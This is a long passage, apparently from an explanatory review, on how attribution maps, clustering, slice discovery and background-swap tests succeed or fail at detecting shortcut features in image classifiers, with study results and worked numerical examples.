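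Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08. Both were variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. The maps did mark the planted background, since all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient ideal that weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene.

The maps were worse at revealing the other bugs. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the map for a mislabelled example looked much the same whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). When the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, its gradient maps looked so much like those of a network trained on clothing (SSIM 0.70) that someone comparing them by eye would have missed the difference, even though the two rankings of the pixels had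 a correlation of about zero.

The study also asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model with the spurious background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

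Most participants who saw the faulty model noted that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the model, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than models with other bugs. They rejected those other models mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A network that uses a shortcut gives right answers on ordinary pictures, so users can notice the problem there only from the map. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on maps in a field where they can't check the labels themselves.

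### When nobody knows what to look for

In these experiments the researchers knew where the shortcut was. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know. They planted three signals, one at a time, in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. In hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the children who had not reached puberty. The other tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

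To test whether a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They treated a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched whichever signal was added. They could then check the maps against this independent measure. The table gives the SSIM scores for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays.

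| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged picture, network that uses the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged picture, normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tagged picture, one network against the other | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Untagged picture, one network against the other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

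The maps marked the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to mark it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. Gradient maps scored 0.71 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag for the network that used it, and 0.76 for the normal one. A bright tag on a single map is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut.

The comparison on untagged pictures simulates the position of a builder who has never seen the signal. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the maps of both networks look alike, the builder would have no warning, and they conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals the shortcut. Their results support this conclusion better for guided backpropagation than for the other three methods. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so those three did give different maps for the two networks.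 But a builder normally has only one network, with no shortcut-free copy for comparison, and a map of an untagged picture cannot show the tag.

The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no method reliably indicated that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A heatmap can show where the network responds, but blur is a property of a region and has no outline of its own.

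Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might use spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions alone, SmoothGrad maps, or one of two other kinds of explanation.

Among people who did not receive the warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The warning did not help SmoothGrad users, whose median stayed at 3. The only group with a median as low as 2 had received the warning and seen scores for named concepts, including the planted signal.

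### Confirming a suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this that a builder who already suspects a visible signal should choose inputs that contain it and compute the attribution for the class associated with it. Both steps require a hypothesis about the signal. Without one, whether the builder finds the signal depends on which pictures they happen to examine.

Suppose 1% of the pictures carry a tag. A builder who inspects 50 maps at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The builder then has to notice that the tag is bright and treat this as a sign of a fault, but in these experiments the tag was often bright for networks without the fault too. Clustering thousands of maps makes the builder more likely to find the tag, but it doesn't make each map more reliable.

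Once someone suspects that a classifier relies on the tag, editing the pictures is a better test than making another map. The builder can erase the tag from pictures that have it, paste it onto pictures that don't, and count the predictions that change. The 2022 study used this test to establish which of its networks relied on the signal.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no refinement of the attribution formula will solve this problem for a large family of methods, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. These methods have the completeness property and are also *linear*, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

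Three small classifiers illustrate the problem. Each computes a score from one feature, the amount of grass g. The picture being explained has g = 0.5, and the baseline has no grass, so g = 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines its attribution, which is the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0.

| Score | Attribution to grass at g = 0.5 | Change in score if g rises to 0.6 |
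|---|---|---|
| A(g) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B(g) = max(−2g, 2g − 1) | 0 | +0.2 |
| C(g) = 2g − 1 | 1 | +0.2 |

Classifier A ignores grass, so its attribution for grass is zero. Classifier B responds strongly to grass, but its score falls and then rises by the same amount between the baseline and the picture, so its attribution is also zero. B and C behave identically for every g above 0.25, yet their attributions differ because the two classifiers differ at the baseline, far from the picture. A user who took zero attribution to mean that the score does not depend on grass would therefore be wrong about B.

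The theorem extends this to models with many features and to any behaviour a user might ask about. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, meet this last condition.

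Under these assumptions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. So for every model that ignores a feature there is another that responds to it and receives the same attribution. Now take any rule that reads the attribution and answers "relies" with probability p. It gives both models the same p, so it is right about the model that responds with probability p and right about the model that ignores the feature with probability 1 − p. If *sensitivity* is the rule's worst success rate on models that respond, and *specificity* its worst on models that ignore the feature, then

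specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves exactly this bound, with 0.5 for each.

The guarantee that fails covers every possible model, but training does not produce arbitrary models, so attributions might still be reliable for trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this possibility in two ways. They showed that for a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction of change between a quarter and a half of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared attributions with what happened when they varied one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images.

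The image result is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it may seem, because each feature in that experiment was a single pixel, which the researchers varied by up to 10% of its range. A watermark covers hundreds of pixels, and a map might locate it even if the value at each pixel predicts little.

Despite the theorem, the gradient is reliable for very small changes, and in the table it would be 0 for A and 2 for both B and C. Most attribution methods also identify linear models correctly. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and running the model many times on altered inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. It proves that when one group of features is correlated, attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions, while group attributions can succeed.

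### Salience and usefulness

In a famous success for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that the maps for a classifier that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark occurred mostly in one class, so the network could have used it as a cue. But watermarks are also bright and have sharp edges, so the maps might have highlighted this one even if the network didn't use it.

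Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, set up an experiment to separate these explanations. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced set, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about the label. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

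The networks trained on the confounded set did use the watermark. They scored 0.92 on confounded test pictures but only 0.79 on balanced ones, while the networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture. The score is the chance that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and rose to about 2 with one, whichever set the network had trained on.

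The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures accounted for 2% or 3%. In a comparison of all three training sets, the choice of set accounted for 8% to 31%, but this difference was unhelpful because the highest ratios came from networks trained without any watermarked pictures.

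The researchers got further evidence by reversing the colour code. They stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and retrained the networks. The networks were as accurate as before, but gradient-based SHAP and one other method now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for two of the three training sets. Much of this follows from the formula for integrated gradients, which, with a baseline of zeros, gives a bright watermark a large multiplier under the original code and a small one under the reversed code.

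Two details of the design limit the conclusion. The researchers took absolute values, which discarded the signs, the part of an integrated-gradients map that changed most clearly when the weights were randomized in the 2018 sanity checks. Some of the importance given to an uninformative watermark may also be correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, so the watermark did disturb their predictions. A network trained on the balanced set may have learned to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. In both cases the map would mark something that affects the score but isn't a shortcut.

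A watermark that looks bright on an attribution map could still indicate a shortcut, a disturbance or just high pixel values, which makes the map hard for a builder to interpret. Clark and colleagues used one standard type of network with default settings, so other combinations of network and settings may do better. A companion experiment on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with overall brightness as the planted cue, gave similar results for every method but one.

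### Replies from people who use the maps

Defenders of attribution mostly accept that looking at maps is not enough and have worked on choosing better methods. The usual check is a deletion test like the one Jain and colleagues ran on LIME's rankings. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this test can fail to favour any method. In one example, a network that detects security flaws in computer code lost 72% of its confidence when the researchers deleted the fifth of the words that either gradient maps or integrated gradients ranked highest, but 88% when they deleted a random fifth.

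An alternative test uses a known cue planted in the training pictures. Researchers continue training a finished network on pictures with a small trigger, such as a patch, that always goes with one label, and save copies of the network along the way. As the trigger's influence on the prediction grows, a good attribution method should place more of the trigger among its top-ranked features at the same pace. In one example, the correlation between the two trends was 0.98 for gradient maps and 0.61 for LIME. By this test, integrated gradients worked on complex data for which the deletion test had rated every method inadequate.

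This design avoids the problem of salience because only the network changes. The picture and the trigger stay the same, so the trigger's brightness cannot produce the trend. The test still shows only that a method follows a cue whose position the tester knows. He and colleagues report that methods chosen this way also helped them detect spurious correlations when debugging networks.

Other researchers have tried to improve the metrics used to score attribution maps. Quantus, an open-source toolkit, collects many of these metrics, but they can be as misleading as the maps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular metric called Average Drop. It measures how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted parts of a picture are kept, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score.

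One study tested which metrics track the true quality of attribution maps, using images of circles, squares and triangles drawn over crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so a correct map should mark only the shape. Of the metrics compared, Average Drop agreed least with the maps' true quality, and the study's own metric, ARCC, agreed most. ARCC combines how the prediction responds when pixels are removed in order of rank, how stable the map is, and how small an area it covers. On a second artificial dataset, ARCC did no better than the pixel-removal test alone.

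Giving smaller attribution maps higher scores suits tasks where the network relies on a small shape. But if a network classifies cows by their pasture, it uses most of the picture, and a correct map of that shortcut would score lower because of its size.

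## Finding patterns across many predictions

A builder who inspects attribution maps one at a time may never reach an image that contains the shortcut. Software can go through thousands of predictions and pick out patterns worth checking. Some tools group similar attribution maps, some search for kinds of input on which the classifier often fails, and some describe candidate features in words and score them. These results only suggest which features the classifier relies on. To test whether it relies on a particular feature, the builder still has to alter that feature and see whether the predictions change.

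### Grouping similar maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters attribution maps. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.

SpRAy starts by computing a map for every picture of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

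R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the share that unit j received, and z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a share of 2 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the class score.

The software then shrinks all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps, and measures how similar they are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, give a common formula for the similarity of maps h_i and h_j:

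s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ controls how quickly it falls. The software usually keeps only each map's similarities to its nearest neighbours and sets the rest to zero. It collects the similarities in a table S and computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D holds each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of L, listed from the smallest up, indicate how many clusters there are.

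In a small example with four maps, two mark a tag in the corner and two mark a horse. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, ignoring each map's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The big jump after the second one, called an *eigengap*, suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.33 gives both tag maps one value and both horse maps the opposite value, so an ordinary clustering method can easily separate them. A person then looks at pictures from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

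Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that is not a deep network. The maps formed four clusters. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it responded to a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

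This was the watermark mentioned in the previous section. The researchers had already found it by inspecting individual maps, and had edited pictures to test its effect. Removing the watermark greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing it hardly changed the predictions of a deep network trained for the same task.

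The researchers already knew about the tag, so this example doesn't show that clustering finds things people miss, but a result for the deep network is better evidence. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane maps that marked the padding, a pattern the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

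Later software makes the analysis easier to run. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a step that plots the spectral coordinates in two dimensions, so a person can look for clusters by eye. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes a set of packages in which Zennit computes the maps and CoRelAy clusters them.

Delzer and Bender describe a case that suits SpRAy well, in which half the pictures of the digit 0 were red and all other digits were white. The maps split cleanly into two groups, one for zeros classified by colour and one for zeros classified by shape. Because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, Delzer and Bender recommend maps from deeper layers, where different units may respond to each. In their wider tests, however, SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with datasets in which very few pictures broke the spurious correlation. Those pictures may produce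 too few maps to form a cluster.

Errors in the maps also affect the clusters. The experiments in the previous section showed that a map can mark a bright tag even when the network does not use it. Thousands of such maps would form a neat but misleading "tag" cluster.

### Comparing maps across models

With SpRAy, a person has to work out what each cluster means. OSCAR (ordinal scoring correlations for attribution representations) instead starts from an attribute the builder already suspects, such as a patient's sex. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues designed OSCAR for cues that are hard to see in the picture (*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, 2025).

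OSCAR compares the audited classifier with two other models, one that predicts the suspected attribute and one that predicts the intended label but is trained on data balanced so that the attribute only weakly predicts the label. For each model, the software divides every attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test pictures.

The audited classifier and the attribute model may rank regions alike for harmless reasons, for instance because both ignore the edges of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses the *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the balanced model's ranks can explain. If T is the audited classifier, A the attribute model and B the balanced model, and each r is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, then

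ρ = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

Suppose T and A each have a correlation of 0.5 with B. If T and A have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for B is 0, because their shared resemblance to B explains all of the 0.25. If their correlation with each other is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.6.

Achara and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 10,000 training pictures, only 25 showed blond men and only 25 showed non-blond women. The partial correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.96. In a similar test on chest X-rays, where sex was correlated with fluid around the lungs, it was 0.91. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell below zero on the faces and towards zero on the X-rays, while *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy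 on the subgroup where the classifier does worst, rose.

The researchers trained a decoder to recover gender from the deep features of the hair classifiers, a simpler check that would have missed this difference. The decoder scored 0.982 for the most biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Both networks contained information about gender, but only the biased one did very badly on the rare combinations.

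OSCAR also includes a significance test, which shuffles the regions 10,000 times to see how often a correlation this strong arises by chance. The test probably overstates the evidence, because shuffling assumes that the regions vary independently. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, whose maps are too coarse for that to be true of neighbouring regions on a fine grid.

Achara and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing how the trained networks used the regions that the method identified. They weakened activations in regions linked to the attribute and strengthened those in regions linked to the intended label. On the faces, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. When they applied the same weights to the wrong places, it averaged 21%, so the location mattered. On the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for ResNet-50 and fell slightly for a second network.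 The researchers suggest that this is because fluid does not appear in one fixed place, so a single map for all patients is a poor guide.

OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, enough data to train a balanced model, and pictures that all show roughly the same thing in the same region. Cropped faces meet the last condition, but holiday photographs wouldn't.

### Shortcuts that move about the picture

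Averaging over a dataset can hide a shortcut. If a tag is at the bottom left of half the pictures and at the top right of the other half, neither corner stands out in the overall ranking as it does in single pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAR to make the comparison separately for each picture and then look for recurring patterns.

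For each region, the method takes the part of the audited classifier's rank that the balanced model doesn't explain, and does the same for the attribute model. It standardizes both and multiplies them. A positive product means the audited classifier and the attribute model differ from the balanced model in the same direction, and these products form a "shortcut map". Swapping the roles of the attribute model and the balanced model gives a "task map". The method then describes each picture's pair of maps as a mixture of a few typical patterns (eight in the main experiments), which the researchers call *shortcut groups*.

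Error rates differed widely between groups. For one vision transformer trained to classify hair colour, nine of the ten pictures most typical of one group showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the classifier got nine wrong. The researchers also formed groups from half the test pictures and used those groups' error rates to rank the other half by risk of error. For every dataset and network they tried, the riskiest fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors.

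These results show that the groups help locate errors, but not that the marked regions cause them. To test whether they do, the researchers masked the regions. If the classifier used a shortcut there, masking should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. The table gives that gap, in percentage points, for vision transformers with the maps of the shortcut groups.

| Pictures and suspected attribute | Nothing masked | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
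|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender | 23.7 | 28.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Birds, background | 41.6 | 42.5 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Tissue samples, hospital | 31.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| Skin lesions, image source | 38.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

The gap narrowed on the X-rays and skin lesions but not on the other three datasets. On the skin lesions, masking the task regions narrowed it as much as masking the shortcut regions. On the tissue samples, masking the shortcut regions did more harm than masking random ones. A hospital's staining and scanner affect the whole image, so there may be no region to mask. Missingness bias may also have affected these results.

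Changing activations inside the network worked better. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions together narrowed the average gap for both types of network on all five datasets. The gap narrowed by 12.8 points for the transformer on X-rays but by only 0.1 for ResNet-50. Because this method changes two things at once, it does not measure how much the classifier relied on the shortcut. The researchers also warn against reading the maps as causal evidence, since a product can be positive where both models give a region *less* importance than expected.

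### Searching for groups with many errors

A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a property and on which the classifier behaves similarly, often badly. *Slice discovery* is the search for such groups when nobody has labelled the property. If the inputs didn't have to share a property, the best result would be a list of all the classifier's mistakes, which has a 100% error rate but doesn't explain them.

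Barlow, which Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, introduced for image classifiers, works as follows:

1. Collect the images of one class and mark each as right or wrong, according to the audited classifier's prediction.
2. Run the images through a second network and record its deep features.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about which images the classifier gets wrong.
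4. Fit a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that separates right from wrong using thresholds on those features.
5. Report each resulting group whose error rate is well above the average for the class and which contains a sizeable share of the errors.
6. Show a person what the features respond to, using the images that activate them most, heatmaps, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the feature.

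The second network is trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors. People tend to find the deep features of such networks easier to recognise. These features describe the images, but the audited classifier may not compute them.

Singla and colleagues ran Barlow on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the roughly 1,300 training images in each class. The classifier got 30.9% of the purse images wrong, or about 401. Barlow's decision tree split the purse images on a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The classifier got 257 of the roughly 615 images that scored low on this feature wrong, an error rate of 41.8%, compared with 21% for the other 685. The low-scoring group therefore contained 47% of the images but 64% of the errors.

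Knowing about the buckle removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about which purses the classifier will get wrong. Barlow is meant to give engineers a short description of where errors concentrate, and a feature can be useful for that without predicting individual errors well.

The same procedure can group images by predicted class instead of true class. When the classifier predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall, and 31.8% of the time when a feature that seemed to respond to dog collars had a low value. Singla and colleagues suggest adding pictures of ridgebacks without collars to the training data.

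Other methods form the groups differently. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Domino as a method that looks for subgroups in an *embedding*, a space in which a network places similar images close together. Saachi Jain, Hannah Lawrence and colleagues proposed *failure directions* in 2022. For each class, they fit a linear boundary in an embedding between the images a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The direction across the boundary gives a scale from easy to hard images. Another approach uses influence scores to group test images whose predictions depend on the same training examples.

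### Whether people can name what a group has in common

A slice is of little use if people can't tell what its members have in common. Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 features to 312 crowd workers, usually with five workers per feature. More than 800 features averaged above 3 on a five-point scale for both ease of description and confidence. Workers found the heatmaps the most helpful aid. But the workers were rating their own understanding, and they could have been confident about a wrong description.

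The researchers also gave Barlow to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, each of whom examined two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. The first group always came from a set that crowd workers had found easy, which makes these results less impressive. The other four practitioners had trouble with features that combined two things, such as sky and wires, or couldn't see how an image's appearance related to the feature's value.

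Practitioners readily drew conclusions from what they saw. One said a feature linked to seat-belt errors "looks like a hair detector" and should not be used. Most would have responded by collecting more data. Neither the slice nor the pictures could show whether the classifier used hair, so they might have collected some of the wrong data.

Interactive tools such as Zeno are more manual. The builder defines a slice of the data and compares the classifier's results on it with its results on other data. This is useful when the builder already has a suspicion to check.

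### Slices that arise by chance

A search through many possible groups will turn up some with high error rates by luck. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of the images in a class wrong, and none of 2,048 features is related to its errors. If each feature picks out ten images, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 3.3%. The search would return around 67 groups with an error rate of 50% or more. A person looking at the ten images in one of these groups can usually think of something they have in common.

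A high error rate is less likely to be due to chance in a large group than in a small one. The purse group has about 615 images, and its error rate is roughly eight standard errors above what a random group of that size would show, so chance is not a plausible explanation even after a search of thousands of features. But a more complicated search produces more findings. Barlow found a group that met its thresholds in 60% of the ImageNet classes with one-level trees and in 90% with three-level trees. The additional findings may be subtler failures or noise that the deeper trees had more chances to fit.

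The simplest protection against groups that arose by chance is to search for groups on one set of images and measure their error rates on another. The error rate of a chance group will fall back to the average. The test of shortcut groups on held-out images followed this design.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a high error rate can also come from careless grouping, and propose a different check. Their system, GH-ESD, is mainly for object detectors, which find and outline objects in a picture. It uses a language model to generate conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night", and a second model that handles both images and text to estimate how well each object fits the description. The system keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

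In the default version, the system calculates this trend over many small windows of the data and uses the steepest one. Taking the maximum of many noisy estimates is another way that chance can produce an apparent pattern. An alternative version is stricter, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05, but the 0.05 threshold still needs adjusting when the system tests hundreds of conditions.

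On a benchmark of detector failures, GH-ESD reached a precision of 0.73 among its ten top-ranked results, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. Experts had defined the failure patterns in advance, and the benchmark's builders replaced all errors outside those patterns with correct answers. In practice, a tool also has to separate real patterns from scattered mistakes, so its precision may be lower.

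### Proposing features in words

Searches for slices need labelled images. A company that buys access to a classifier over the internet may have neither the training data nor the weights. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the probabilities the classifier returns. The method searches for a written description such that an image made from it gets the highest possible probability for a chosen class.

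In each round, an image generator turns the current description into a picture, and the classifier returns a probability s_t for the class. UNBOX compares this with a running average of earlier rounds:

trend = s_t − (average of earlier scores, weighted towards recent ones)

It also computes how far the score is below a target:

distance = max(0, target − s_t)

If the earlier average is 0.20, the new score is 0.35 and the target is 0.90, then the trend is +0.15 and the distance is 0.55. The software converts these numbers into short written instructions. The trend indicates whether the last change helped, and the distance indicates whether the next change should be large or small. One language model uses the instructions to criticise the description, and another rewrites it in at most 20 words. UNBOX records high-scoring descriptions and the words in them, and returns the highest-scoring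 words at the end.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ImageNet and on two datasets with known spurious correlations, Waterbirds and CelebA. They report that it performed competitively with methods that have access to a model's internals. UNBOX doesn't need that access, which makes outside audits of commercial classifiers more practical.

The descriptions still need checking, because the generator has learned correlations of its own. If it draws "a cow" in a meadow, the score may come from the grass. Conversely, "pasture" may score highly because the generator tends to put a cow in it. A builder could look at the generated pictures and then compare the scores for an empty meadow and a cow on sand.

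### From a pattern to a tested dependence

A classifier may not use the feature that defines a slice, even if the slice is large and reappears in new data. For example, a classifier that ignores collars could still produce Barlow's ridgeback result. Suppose it labels 100 dogs "Rhodesian ridgeback" and is right about 80. Half of those 80 wear collars, but only two of the other 20 dogs do.

| Dogs labelled "ridgeback" | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
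|---|---|---|---|
| With a collar | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Without a collar | 40 | 18 | 31% |

The error rate is six times as high without a collar, but adding or removing a collar would not change any predictions. A collar's presence only helps predict which of the classifier's answers are right. Groups based on the true class have a similar problem, since purses without buckles may be hard to recognise because they are made of cloth or have unusual shapes, rather than because they lack buckles.

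The builder can test whether collars affect the predictions by editing them into and out of the photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. If the predictions do not change, collecting more pictures of ridgebacks without collars is unlikely to solve the problem.

Some newer systems automate part of this work. MAIA, which MIT researchers introduced in 2024, is an agent built on a model that handles images and text. It plans experiments on a vision network and uses other software to generate and edit the test images. A self-reflective agent from 2025 proposes visual attributes that a model may rely on, tests them, and revises its hypothesis when the results do not fit. Its developers evaluated it on models built to depend on known attributes so they could check its answers, which is impossible for an ordinary classifier whose shortcuts are unknown.

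## Changing backgrounds and rendering scenes to test reliance

Pasting an object onto a new background makes a counterfactual input, but the edit also changes the picture in other ways. Cutting out a cow leaves rough edges, and these may confuse a classifier that ignores backgrounds. A good test therefore includes a control, a picture with the same kind of edit but no change in the factor of interest:

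effect of background = accuracy on edited pictures with the usual background − accuracy on edited pictures with a different one

Suppose a classifier recognises 95 of 100 cows in the original photographs, 80 when the cows are cut out and pasted onto a different meadow, and 60 when they are pasted onto sand. Cutting and pasting accounts for 15 of the 35 additional failures on sand, and the change from meadow to sand accounts for the other 20.

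### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test of this kind called ImageNet-9. They merged ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures each. They used the GrabCut algorithm to outline each object and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. To get a background without its object, they covered the object with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They didn't fill the gap with a neural network, because it might have learned to put an insect in a gap in a flower.

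They then pasted each object onto a background from the same class (Mixed-Same) or from a randomly chosen class (Mixed-Rand). The difference in accuracy between the two is the *background gap*. The table gives results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine broad classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
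| Object on same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on random-class background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap, in points | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The two networks had nearly the same score on the original pictures, but the one trained on nine classes relied on the background more than twice as much. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for the others. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it.

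The ImageNet-trained network lost 13.9 points of accuracy when its objects were moved to another background of the same class, and only 6.0 more when the background came from a random class. Without the same-class swap as a control, a builder would have attributed all 19.9 points to the background.

The same caution applies to the study's estimate that about 35% of pictures can be classified correctly only with their original background. The estimate counts every picture that a network classified correctly in its original form but misclassified on a random background, so it includes errors caused by cutting and pasting.

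Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background made the network label up to 52% of the other objects "insect". These figures measure how badly a network can fail when the background is chosen to mislead it, not how often it fails on ordinary backgrounds.

A check on the test used a network trained on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background carried no information. This network scored 17.3 points higher than an ordinary network on the random-background test. On backgrounds alone, it scored only about 15%, where guessing would give 11%. Its accuracy on the original pictures was lower, because the background helps there.

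### What later networks score

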